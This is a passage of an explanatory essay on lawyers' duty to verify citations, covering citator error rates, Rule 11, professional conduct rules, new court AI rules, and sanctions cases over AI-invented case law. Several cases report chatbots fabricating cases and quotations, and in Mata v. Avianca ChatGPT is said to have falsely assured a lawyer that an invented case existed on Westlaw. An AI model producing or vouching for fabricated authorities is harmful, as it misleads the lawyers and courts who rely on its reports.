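Later research gives some support to Taylor's advice to consult both services. In 2013 Susan Nevelow Mart, then director of the law library at the University of Colorado, compared the citing cases that KeyCite and Shepard's returned for particular points of law in 90 decisions. About a third of the results overlapped, and many of the cases that appeared on just one service were relevant. She suggested using several research sources to make up for the gaps. Her study was about finding relevant cases in general, so it doesn't measure how often a second citator catches an overruling that the first missed.

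Hellyer found that Shepard's got 33% of negative relationships wrong and KeyCite got 38% wrong. If their errors were independent, both services would be wrong about the same relationship roughly one time in eight (0.33 × 0.38 ≈ 0.125).

Errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because some opinions are harder to interpret than others. Suppose half the relationships are plain and half are obscure, and each service gets one in six of the plain ones and one in two of the obscure ones wrong. Each service's overall error rate is still one third, but both are wrong on 1/36 of the plain relationships and 1/4 of the obscure ones, which averages 5/36, or about one in seven. The errors would overlap this much even if the two teams of editors worked independently.

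| Assumption, with each service wrong a third of the time | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 11% |
| Half the relationships are harder for both services | 14% |
| The second service repeats half of the first one's errors | 17% |
| Both services make exactly the same errors | 33% |

Westlaw's and Lexis's editors read the same court opinions, so a problem in an opinion can reach both databases. Both services, for example, loaded the invented *Varghese* case from the same court order. Both also depend heavily on citations, so they can easily miss a decision that contradicts an older one without naming it. Filevine reports that in a test of 14 such silent overrulings, its own tool caught all of them, while KeyCite and Shepard's caught none, which means that checking both would have been no better than checking one. Filevine had a commercial reason to pick cases its rivals would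 miss, but the result is plausible.

Kirschenfeld's 17 cases can't show how often the two services are wrong about the same case. Both were wrong in only 2, slightly fewer than the 3 or so expected if their errors were independent. But he had already excluded cases in which the services used the same or nearly the same words, so the sample couldn't include identical mistakes.

A second citator is still worth consulting, because a disagreement between the two gives the lawyer a reason to read the opinion, even without knowing which service is right. If neither shows a warning, the lawyer or AI agent knows only that two fallible indexes had no negative label for the case on the day of the search. That is good evidence, but not proof, that the case is still good law.

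Both services can also give a warning that is too weak. In early 2015, KeyCite and Shepard's each had a yellow signal on *Mulhall v. Advance Security*, a 1994 appeals court decision, and each listed the same later opinion as the most negative. Kirschenfeld judged that both had described that opinion accurately. Bad Law Bot found a different opinion, in which a trial court cited *Mulhall* as "overruled on other grounds" by a 2003 decision. If that court was right, Shepard's definitions called for a red signal.

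## The rules that make lawyers answerable for what they cite

When a citator makes a mistake, the lawyer who relied on it, not its publisher, has to explain the mistake to the judge. The client can sue the lawyer for the loss, the judge can impose sanctions such as a fine or an award of the other side's fees, and disciplinary authorities can suspend or disbar the lawyer. Lawyers faced these consequences long before AI, and the older rules cover more than most of the AI rules that courts have written since 2023.

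### Malpractice, and what the publishers promise

In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), Rosemary Smith sued the lawyer who had represented her in her California divorce. He had not claimed a share of her husband's National Guard retirement benefits for her, or properly researched whether she was entitled to one. A jury awarded her $100,000, and the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The court expected lawyers to know the elementary rules that well-informed lawyers know. They also had to find less familiar rules that, in the court's words, "may readily be found by standard research techniques" (quoted in *Ethical Obligations*, Bast and Harrell's 2004 review of the penalties for poor legal research and writing). Failing to consult a familiar legal encyclopedia could count as evidence of incompetence. Lawyers did not have to guarantee that their advice was right, but where the law was unsettled,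 they had to do reasonable research and make an informed choice.

*Smith v. Lewis* itself needs to be checked for validity, because a year later, in *In re Marriage of Brown*, the same court disapproved part of what it had written about pensions. The duty to do research survived. Bast and Harrell cite *Smith* without mentioning *Brown*, one footnote after warning that skipping the citator "can cause grave problems". The omission does no harm, because they rely only on the part that survived.

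Citator publishers accept very little liability for errors. Under its general terms, LexisNexis supplies its online services "as is", excludes liability for errors and omissions, and caps any damages at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Thomson Reuters's terms for Westlaw are similar. A client can therefore lose a case through an error that nobody has to pay for. Suppose a lawyer runs every citation through Shepard's, reads the negative decisions, and still misses an overruling because the editors never listed it. The lawyer used a standard research technique, so a malpractice claim would probably fail, and the contract protects the publisher.

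### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to most papers that parties file in civil cases in the federal trial courts. Anyone who presents such a paper, whether a lawyer or a pro se litigant (someone without a lawyer), certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal contentions are "warranted by existing law" or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. State courts have their own versions of the rule.

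Because the rule refers to "existing" law, it covers whether the law a lawyer cites is valid. Judge Castel held in *Mata v. Avianca* that an invented case is not existing law. A rule that a higher court has overruled is not existing law either, though a lawyer may still argue that a court should restore it.

The idea that a signature vouches for a document's contents is older than the federal rules. Originally, a lawyer's signature certified only that a pleading (the document setting out a claim or defense) was in the proper form. An 1842 rule for federal courts treated the signature as affirming that there was "good ground" for the pleading. According to *Reasonable Inquiry Under Rule 11* (1985), an Indiana Law Review note, that phrase seems to come from a treatise by Joseph Story, the justice who sent Greenleaf his lists of weakened cases.

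The 1938 version of Rule 11 kept the "good ground" requirement, but judges punished only willful violations and rarely found any. From 1938 to 1976 there were 23 reported attempts to have a pleading struck as a sham. In 1983 the Supreme Court amended the rule to require a reasonable inquiry, and judges began to apply an objective standard based on what a reasonable lawyer would have done. Sincere belief was no longer enough. The rules committee later called the excuse it wanted to eliminate "empty-head pure-heart". The 1983 version also made sanctions mandatory for any violation. Fewer than 20 reported cases a year raised the rule through most of the 1970s, but nearly 80 did in 1983.

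The committee listed four things that affect how much inquiry is reasonable: how much time the lawyer had, whether they had to rely on the client for the facts, whether their reading of the law was plausible, and whether they depended on another lawyer's work. These factors may excuse some mistaken interpretations or emergency filings, but they do little to excuse a lawyer who never looked up a case, since looking one up takes minutes.

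Lawyers complained that the 1983 rule was harsh and discouraged new legal theories, and in 1993 the Supreme Court softened it. Judges no longer have to impose sanctions, and any sanction they do impose must be no harsher than deterrence requires. A party who wants sanctions must serve the motion on the other side and wait 21 days before filing it with the court. During this period, which lawyers call the safe harbor, the other side can avoid sanctions on that motion by withdrawing or correcting the challenged paper.

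The 1993 amendments also extended the certification from signing a paper to "later advocating" it, so a citation must still be valid when a lawyer relies on it in later argument. A lawyer who filed a brief relying on *Chevron* deference in May 2024 described the law correctly. The same lawyer could not safely present that argument as current law at a hearing in July, because the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in between. Rule 11 doesn't require lawyers to keep updating old briefs, but they can't go on defending an argument after learning that it has lost its basis.

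#### Who answers for the signature

A signer can't hand the duty to someone else. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a judge could not use the 1983 rule to sanction a law firm for a paper that one of its partners had signed. The rule applied only to the individual signer, whose responsibility was "personal" and "nondelegable". A lawyer who signs a paper has to apply their own judgment to it, even if a trusted colleague prepared it.

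The 1993 version of the rule overturned *Pavelic* on whether firms can be liable but kept the signer's personal duty, and lawyers still cite the case for that duty. A judge must now hold the firm jointly responsible for a violation by its partner, associate or employee, unless the circumstances are exceptional. The rule forbids monetary sanctions against a represented client for a baseless legal argument.

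Courts disagree about what a judge must find before sanctioning a lawyer without a motion from the other side. The committee wrote in 1993 that judges would ordinarily do this only in situations "akin to a contempt of court". *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that most federal appeals courts still use the objective standard. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits look for conduct resembling contempt, and the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires subjective bad faith. The disagreement matters a great deal for invented cases because judges are generally the ones who raise them. A lawyer in Manhattan who was extremely careless but honest might escape a Rule 11 sanction that a lawyer in Philadelphia would receive.

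### Competence, candor and supervision

Disciplinary authorities apply a separate set of rules, which most states have based on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The Model Rules are binding only where a state has adopted them. Four of them apply directly to citations.

Rule 1.1 requires competence, including thoroughness and preparation. Bast and Harrell illustrate it with *Baldayaque v. United States* (2003), in which a prisoner's wife hired a lawyer to challenge her husband's sentence. The lawyer did no research and told her the deadline had passed, when nearly fourteen months remained. The Second Circuit found that the lawyer had violated the state's version of the rule.

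Under Rule 3.3, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of law to the court, and must correct an earlier one if it was material. The lawyer must also disclose directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the other side has not cited it. This duty covers only authority "known to the lawyer", so a lawyer who never opens a citator might not violate it. A disciplinary panel can, however, infer knowledge from the circumstances. Rule 1.1 and Rule 11 cover much of the remaining gap, because under them a lawyer who should have looked cannot use ignorance as a defense.

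Rule 5.1 requires partners and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers under them follow the rules. Rule 5.3 imposes similar duties for supervising nonlawyers who assist them, such as paralegals and outside research services. A partner can face discipline over a junior lawyer's unchecked brief even if the partner never signed it, but one bad citation doesn't prove that the partner failed to supervise with reasonable care.

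### Lawyers who skipped the citator

Judges scolded lawyers for not checking their authorities well before lawyers used chatbots. In *Fletcher v. State* (1994), a federal trial judge in Florida noted that the plaintiffs had cited one case that had been overruled and another that had been reversed. Both cases were real, so confirming that they existed would not have revealed the problem.

In *Glassalum Engineering Corp. v. 392208 Ontario Ltd.* (1986), a Florida appeals court reminded lawyers that they must Shepardize their cases and mind their p's and q's when they did, a joke about Shepard's letter codes, in which q stood for "questioned". In *Gosnell v. Rentokil* (1997), Judge Milton Shadur of the federal trial court in Chicago called it inexcusable not to Shepardize every cited case routinely, since Westlaw and Lexis had made it so easy. The Utah Supreme Court, in *Meadowbrook v. Flower*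 (1998), called the process fundamental to legal research and said it took only minutes on a computer.

Courts have also punished lawyers for misrepresenting real cases. In *Precision Specialty Metals v. United States* (2003), the Federal Circuit found that a government lawyer had violated Rule 11 by cutting significant passages out of the opinions she quoted. The words she quoted were in the opinions, but her cuts distorted what the courts had written. A program that only checked whether the quoted words appeared in the opinions could have missed the distortion.

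These decisions show that judges treated checking whether cited cases were valid and supported a lawyer's claims as part of ordinary legal work. They don't show how often lawyers got caught, or that the consequences were usually serious. In 2012 and again in 2019, the law blog Litigation and Trial, written by a practicing lawyer, reviewed decisions about lawyers failing to cite contrary precedent. It concluded both times that judges are more likely to admonish a lawyer than to grant sanctions.

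### How far a lawyer must look for contrary cases

Discussions of this question usually start with two appeals court decisions. In *Jorgenson v. County of Volusia* (1988), the Eleventh Circuit upheld sanctions against a lawyer who had left out adverse precedent. In *Golden Eagle Distributing Corp. v. Burroughs Corp.* (1986), the Ninth Circuit reversed sanctions that a trial judge had imposed partly for the same reason.

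William Schwarzer, the trial judge in *Golden Eagle*, wrote an article on Rule 11 that other federal courts cited more than 125 times. He thought the rule required lawyers to be candid with the court, because judges can't decide fairly unless they are fully informed. The lawyers before him had failed to cite a contrary decision and presented an argument for extending the law as if existing law already supported it. They later offered a reasonable argument for their position, but he did not think that excused the original papers.

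The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It found that the motion was not frivolous and that the lawyers could reasonably distinguish the contrary authority. The judges wrote that a lawyer need not "step first into the shoes of opposing counsel" to find everything that might be contrary, and then into the judge's robes to decide whether it really was. They also worried about having to judge the ethics of every paper filed in federal court. Five Ninth Circuit judges wanted the full court to reconsider, and one of them later called the court's approach "a straightforward gutting" of Rule 11. The Seventh Circuit rejected the reasoning and upheld sanctions against lawyers who ignored authority that could have decided the case.

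Quackenbos (1990), in *Rule 11 and Papers Not Warranted by Law*, sides with the Ninth Circuit on omitted authority. She would have judges ask first whether the law could support the filing at all, and then whether the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry before submitting it. She worries that the line between applying the law and extending it is often unclear, so sanctions could depend on how confidently a lawyer wrote. This is a good reason not to punish a lawyer for leaving out a debatable case, but a much weaker reason to excuse one for missing a decision that ended the rule they rely on.

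The two appeals courts also disagree less than they seem to. *Jorgenson* arose from an ex parte proceeding, where the judge hears from only one side, so there was no opponent to supply the missing cases. The reader of a research agent's report is in a similar position to that judge. And in *United States v. Stringfellow* (1990), the Ninth Circuit said that a lawyer should not get away with ignoring controlling cases that make an argument frivolous. So neither court offers much support to a lawyer who relies on an overruled rule without mentioning the overruling. They differ more over cases that a citator might mark as criticized or distinguished, where the lawyer has a real argument that the older case still applies.

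### What courts and bars have written since 2023

In May 2023, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal trial court in northern Texas issued one of the first standing orders on AI. A standing order binds everyone with a case before the judge who issued it, but no one else. Starr's required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft their filings or that a person had checked any AI-drafted language for accuracy in print reporters or traditional legal databases. He pointed out that, unlike lawyers, computer programs don't swear an oath. Less than a month later, both main databases briefly contained the full text of the invented *Varghese* decision. Judge Michael Baylson of Philadelphia required lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they had verified every citation.

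The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar certificate for its whole court in November 2023. Lawyers would have had to confirm that a person had checked any AI-generated text, including citations and legal analysis, for accuracy. The court dropped the plan in June 2024 after public comment. It reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings, and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an otherwise sanctionable offense.

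The American Bar Association issued its Formal Opinion 512 the following month. The opinion is nonbinding advice about the existing Model Rules. The amount of checking it calls for depends on the tool and the task, but for court filings it specifies that lawyers must review AI output, including citations, and correct misstatements of law and any failure to include controlling authority. A decision that overruled the cited case is controlling authority if it comes from a court above the one reading the brief. The opinion therefore comes close to requiring lawyers to confirm that each cited case is still good law, but it doesn't explicitly tell them to.

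California's rule 10.430, in effect since September 2025, applies to courts rather than to the lawyers who appear in them. Each court that allows generative AI must adopt a policy for its use by court staff, and by judges for work other than deciding cases. People covered by the policy must take reasonable steps to verify AI-generated material and correct hallucinated output. A separate proposal from the State Bar of California would change the rule on candor to require lawyers to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a study of how AI models handle missing legal authorities, reports that the public comment period closed on August 6, 2026, and that the change had not taken effect by October.

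Florida has gone further. Its Supreme Court amended the state's court rules in late May 2026 because of concern about hallucinations in filings (Rabb, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*). Filers must now verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by UNC Law Library. By signing a filing, a lawyer represents that they have done this, whether or not AI supplied the authorities, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Watch*. "Accurately cited" could mean that the volume and page are right, or that the case supports the sentence before it. The second, broader reading makes more sense, since a correct page number is little use if the case concerns something else.

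Texas has proposed the most detailed wording. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would require anyone who signs a filing to vouch that they had reviewed it and confirmed its accuracy, including that its "citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The duty would apply to lawyers and pro se litigants, whether or not they used AI. The court expected the change to take effect on October 1, but a list of orders from the Supreme Court of Texas (2026) showed no final approval through September 22, and Demir still described it as a proposal in October.

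| Text | Status | Existence | Support | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | In force | Implied | Implied | Implied by "existing law" |
| Judge Starr's order (2023) | Limited to his cases | Implied by "accuracy" | Implied by "accuracy" | Not named |
| Fifth Circuit proposal (2023) | Abandoned in 2024 | Implied by "accuracy" | Implied by "accuracy" | Not named |
| ABA Opinion 512 (2024) | Advisory | Yes | Yes | Partly, through missing controlling authority |
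| California rule 10.430 (2025) | In force for courts | Implied | Implied | Not named |
| Florida amendment (2026) | Adopted | Yes | Probably | Not named |
| Texas Rule 13 proposal (2026) | No final approval by September 22 | Yes | Yes, for quotations and holdings | Not named |
| State Bar of California proposal (2026) | Not adopted as of October | Yes | Probably | Not named |

None of these texts expressly requires a validity check. A brief that cited *Chevron* today for the duty to defer to agencies could pass the other two checks. In Texas, a judge who wanted to sanction the lawyer would have to rely on the general promise of accuracy or a separate clause against groundless filings.

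Other courts continue to add rules. Connecticut's judges announced in June 2026 that lawyers and people representing themselves must independently verify citations, authorities and evidence produced by generative AI, and that violations could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. In November the Tenth Circuit made human review mandatory for all filings that use AI. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, calls the move unprecedented for a federal appeals court. The Fifth Circuit had decided two years earlier that it didn't need a similar rule.

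### Do AI rules add anything to Rule 11?

There are good reasons for the Fifth Circuit's position. Rule 11 already requires a reasonable inquiry, and any reasonable inquiry would expose an invented case, so a lawyer who files one has broken the rule. It makes no difference to the other side whether the false citation came from a chatbot, a careless assistant or an old brief. A rule limited to generative AI would have to define generative AI, which is hard now that ordinary search engines and word processors include it. Disclosure requirements can also make careful users look suspicious, and the judge still can't tell from a disclosure whether anyone checked the citations.

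The legal scholar Jessica Gunder argued in 2024 that Rule 11 was a poor fit for false citations. It does not cover disputes over discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and its safe harbor lets a lawyer withdraw a false citation without penalty. Judges acting on their own may also have to find something worse than carelessness before imposing sanctions. Raymond Brescia, another legal scholar, sees rules that apply before filing as a complement to sanctions, because sanctions come only after a false citation has wasted people's time.

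Rodriguez would rather amend Rule 11 itself. He proposes an objective standard in every case, no safe harbor for hallucinated authorities, and compensation for the other side even when the judge raised the problem. The safe harbor makes an opponent who discovers a fake case wait 21 days before filing a sanctions motion, and he objects that this can delay telling the judge about it. As he acknowledges, the opponent can still expose the fake case in an ordinary brief, but may then lose the chance to recover the cost of finding it. Compensating the opponent for that work seems the stronger part of his proposal.

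State courts have another reason to act, because their rules can be weaker than the federal one. Under the current Texas rule, a judge can generally sanction a groundless filing only if the signer also acted in bad faith or meant to harass someone. The proposal would make groundlessness enough on its own. Signers would also have to promise that citations are not fabricated, without the usual qualification "to the best of the signer's knowledge", so an honest but careless lawyer could break that promise. Pro se litigants, who may never have heard of a reasonable inquiry, would learn from the proposed rule at least some of what they have to check.

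In most federal courts the new rules add little to lawyers' existing duties, but they can make a violation easier to recognize and prove. A judge who finds an invented case under a rule like Florida's doesn't have to decide whether the whole argument was frivolous. The risk is that people will treat a short list of checks as complete. Rodriguez lists citations to overruled cases as a sign of AI-drafted filings. Yet the minimum checks he wants the rules committee to adopt are that the authorities exist, that they support the claims made for them, and that someone has reviewed the argument for logic, clarity and merit. A lawyer could do all of that without using a citator to see whether a case has been overruled.

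There may be a good reason for leaving validity out. Whether a case exists has a plain answer, but whether later decisions have weakened it is often a matter of judgment, and Hellyer's audit found that even the citators often disagree. A lawyer who had to guarantee that every case was good law could be sanctioned for taking the losing side of a reasonable disagreement. The Texas justices seem to have had this in mind when they added a comment excluding disputes about the interpretation or persuasive force of existing authorities. But a rule could avoid requiring that guarantee and still have signers certify that they had checked each case for later negative treatment on the point cited, read what they found, and disclosed any decision that overruled it.

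## What courts decided about AI-drafted filings

Most court decisions about AI-drafted filings began when a judge or an opposing lawyer looked up a citation and couldn't find the case. Courts have often punished lawyers without establishing whether anyone used AI, because the lawyer who signs a filing must check its citations wherever they came from. The decisions usually involve invented cases. Misdescribed real cases are also common, but outdated authorities are rare.

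### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers argued that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit.

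In *Mata v. Avianca*, Steven Schwartz did the research, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers because Schwartz was not licensed to practice in that federal court. Their firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and its Fastcase subscription covered few federal cases. According to Judge Castel, Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he took to be a kind of super search engine. His first prompt told it to "argue that" Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and it produced an argument that cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and "more cases", and ChatGPT made them up.

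Requests like these are risky because they assume that supporting cases exist. *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026) quotes an earlier court's explanation that AI tools are more likely to invent a case when little or no real authority supports what the user wants.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 1 | LoDuca files the brief after checking its style and grammar but reading none of the cases |
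| March 15 | Avianca's lawyers tell the court they can't find most of the cases, and list seven |
| April 11–12 | Castel orders LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions |
| April 25 | LoDuca files what he has for eight, some only in excerpt, and reports that he can't find the ninth |
| May 4 | Castel orders LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions |
| May 25 | Schwartz admits that ChatGPT supplied fake cases |
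| June 22 | Castel sanctions both lawyers and their firm |

Schwartz looked up the citation for *Varghese*, one of the invented cases, and couldn't find the decision. His testimony doesn't make clear whether he did this before the March filing or only before the April one, but either way he then filed papers relying on the case. He testified that he had thought the missing cases might be unpublished or hard to get. If he had dropped every case he couldn't find, he would have kept the invented ones out of the March filing or, at worst, withdrawn them in April.

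Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis. His May affidavit suggested that he had asked before filing and had been misled by the answer. Twelve days later he said he had asked only after the May 4 order, when he already suspected the case was fake. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith. The question was useless as a check whenever he asked it, because the same program had generated the fake decision.

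A support check would have stopped the filing if LoDuca had asked for the opinions when he reviewed it and tried to read them, because Schwartz had only excerpts at that point. The longer text of *Varghese* that they filed in April begins as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about being kept off an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Only one of the real cases in the brief fully supported the point it was cited for, and another did so in part, so deleting the invented cases would not have saved the argument.

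Castel didn't identify any overruled case in the brief, but checking whether the cited cases were still good law would have revealed that *Varghese* was fake. Its volume and page number belong to *J.D. v. Azar*, a real decision from another court, so a lawyer who ran the citation through a citator before filing would have found either nothing or the wrong case.

Because Castel had raised the matter himself, he could impose sanctions only for subjective bad faith. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith because they had avoided confirming what they had good reason to suspect and had made misleading statements to the court. LoDuca, for instance, had claimed to be on vacation when he asked for more time, but Schwartz was the one going away. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 and ordered the lawyers to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.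 He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem in March or April.

### Owning up and covering up

Lawyers who conceal or repeat their errors have since received much heavier penalties. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, three briefs filed for Joanne Couvrette and her fellow plaintiffs cited 15 invented cases, according to *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), an account by the legal data company Vaquill with page references to the court's orders. The first brief, in January 2025, cited two. The defendants pointed those out on April 4, the same day the plaintiffs filed a second brief with seven more. A third brief, in May, added six more.

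The plaintiffs then filed amended briefs that left out the invented cases but kept the statements of law that had depended on them, now without any citation. In one place, they only removed the quotation marks around a fabricated quotation. Judge Mark Clarke wrote that Stephen Brigandi, the lead lawyer, had "attempted a coverup". He struck the briefs and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. The lawyers had taken no steps to verify their cases in a conventional citator, according to *Parade of Horribles*, a post on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, NWSidebar.

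The penalty totaled $110,204.38. Brigandi owes $95,998.72, and Timothy Murphy, the local lawyer who sponsored his appearance, owes $14,205.66. Only $15,500 of the total is a fine, and the rest, about 86%, reimburses the defendants' legal fees. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026), however, describes the whole sum as a fine on one lawyer. Fortune (2026) reports 23 fabricated citations and eight invented quotations, but it seems to have counted the quotations twice, since 15 invented cases and eight quotations add up to 23.

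Clarke calculated the fine from a schedule that the Oregon Court of Appeals had adopted that month: $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each false quotation. He added the fees because a lawyer who knew the fine in advance might decide that letting a chatbot do the research was worth the risk. The Court of Appeals later departed from its schedule in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission* (2026). The fine would have been at least $16,500, but the court capped it at $10,000, partly because the lawyer had explained the errors in detail and introduced new office procedures. In July 2026, Brigandi asked the court to dismiss Clarke's sanctions order and denied ever using AI.

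In *Whiting*, which arose from a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact in the briefs. The judges counted only clear examples and ignored probable typos. The court ordered the lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, to provide copies of the cited cases and to say who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI, and how they had checked the citations. They provided none of this and claimed the order was void because the clerk had signed it instead of a judge.

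The court fined the two lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs. Bush said the sanctions were severe because the lawyers had committed the new misconduct while appealing earlier sanctions, had both been dishonest with courts before, and had defied the order to explain themselves. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit slaps steep sanctions on two lawyers for fake citations* (2026) points out that the court never expressly found that AI had produced the citations.

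In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a Manhattan lawyer lost his client's case because he repeatedly filed false citations. Judge Katherine Polk Failla imposed case-ending sanctions, saying he had failed to "learn from his mistakes" (National Law Review, *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation*, 2026). He included one false citation in his explanation for the earlier ones (Mondaq, *Court sanctions highlight potential risks of using unchecked AI in litigation*). He then filed another brief with false citations a few days before the hearing on his conduct.

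Lawyers who admitted their errors promptly have done better. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, another Oregon case, a firm that had filed two invented citations acknowledged them at once and took corrective steps on its own, which satisfied the court, NWSidebar reports. The Tenth Circuit ordered a lawyer who had expressed remorse over unverified ChatGPT citations to pay the other side $1,000, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026). In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit said that its punishment, which included a six-month suspension from practice before the court, was severe because of the lawyer's repeated lack of candor. It also said that replacing an invented case with a real one is not enough unless the lawyer admits that the first was a hallucination.

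Judges in several of these cases said that concealment mattered, so the pattern doesn't depend on comparing dollar amounts. Those comparisons are unreliable because the totals also reflect the number of errors and whether the other side recovered its fees. Avianca never asked for its fees in *Mata*, which is one reason the $5,000 is small compared with the amount in *Couvrette*.

### Real cases with false contents

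Many of these filings cite real cases for things the courts never wrote. The *Whiting* briefs cited *Jones v. Hamilton County* as a 2022 Sixth Circuit decision published at 29 F.4th 647, but an unrelated decision from another court appears there. The Sixth Circuit did decide a case called *Jones v. Hamilton County*, in an unpublished 2023 opinion. One brief claimed that *Jones* had exempted people without lawyers from a sanctions statute, when the real decision had upheld sanctions under that statute. Someone who searched only for the name would have found a real case and might have stopped checking.

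Page numbers can reveal the same problem. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a government lawyer cited pages 295 and 296 of a Fourth Circuit decision for a statement about evidence. The decision ends on page 295, and the statement appears nowhere in it.

Courts have punished false quotations and misstatements of real cases much as they punish invented cases. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $7,500 over a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated cases. It held that he was responsible for the brief's contents whether or not he had used AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025). In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), an Oregon appeals court struck a brief that attributed false quotations and legal rules to existing cases. It also refused to accept a replacement, because the lawyer had rewritten so much that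 the other side would have had to answer a new brief.

Partial checks can fail too. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana injury case in which a lawyer used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write a brief. His law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft, but the judge still found seven quotations in the filed version that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The clerk's discovery was a good reason to check every remaining quotation against its source.

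Some filings misstate which court decided a case, and therefore whether the case is binding. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation suit against the head of the bedding company MyPillow, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2025) listed this among the errors in a brief, along with misquotations and invented cases. *Mike Lindell's Atty Sanctioned Again For False Case Citation* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a judge sanctioned one of the lawyers again in May 2026 for another incorrect citation, even though the lawyer blamed human error this time.

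### Specialist legal tools

Courts have shown little sympathy even to lawyers who, unlike Schwartz, used products built for legal research. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), lawyers generated an outline with Google Gemini and two Thomson Reuters legal research products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions. Colleagues at two law firms copied invented cases and quotations from the outline into a brief without checking them.

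The special master, who was handling part of the case for the court, noticed two of the errors. The firms sent him a revised brief that still contained six errors and did not mention AI. He threw out every version of the brief, denied the lawyers the evidence they were seeking, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He found it "scary" that the false material had nearly ended up in a judicial order. It is unclear which product caused the errors, because the lawyers had also used a general chatbot, but he still blamed the firms for failing to check.

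*Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) involved a filing prepared with a law firm's in-house AI platform. Eight of the nine cases cited in the filing did not exist. The judge fined the lawyer who drafted it $3,000 and removed him from the case, but credited him for his honesty.

In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, a lawyer whose brief contained false citations explained that he had used Lexis+ AI and pointed out that LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free legal citations". The parties later agreed to dismiss the case, so it is not a ruling on whether a publisher's advertising can make a lawyer's reliance reasonable. The argument might still help a lawyer whose circuit requires bad faith for sanctions, but it is weak under an objective standard.

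### When several lawyers share the work

LoDuca trusted Schwartz, a colleague he had known for more than 25 years. Castel held that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing the brief without making any inquiry, especially because he knew Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law. The judge in *Wadsworth* likewise fined two lawyers $1,000 each for signing a filing someone else had drafted.

A brief signed by several lawyers may still go unchecked. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a patent case in Kansas, five lawyers signed a defective brief, each assuming that another would check it, according to FindLaw. Judge Julie Robinson imposed fines of $1,000 to $5,000, according to Reuters' *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026), and refused to let the lawyers file a corrected version. She sanctioned four of the five, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations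 In Legal Brief*.

Murphy, the local lawyer in *Couvrette*, did not sign the briefs. He skimmed the first one three days after Brigandi filed it and reviewed none of the later ones. Clarke held that he willfully broke a local rule requiring lawyers in his role to participate meaningfully in the case, but added that the rule doesn't ordinarily require them to confirm the lead lawyer's citations. Murphy owes his share of the fees for providing no oversight at all, not for missing particular fake cases.

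Supervisors have also faced consequences. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case after one of them added citations invented by ChatGPT to two motions. Another of the three led the firm's practice group and had not checked the citations. The judge did not sanction the firm because the judge thought it had acted reasonably. In *Lacey*, the special master blamed weak checking and supervision at both firms, so he sanctioned them and spared the individual lawyers.

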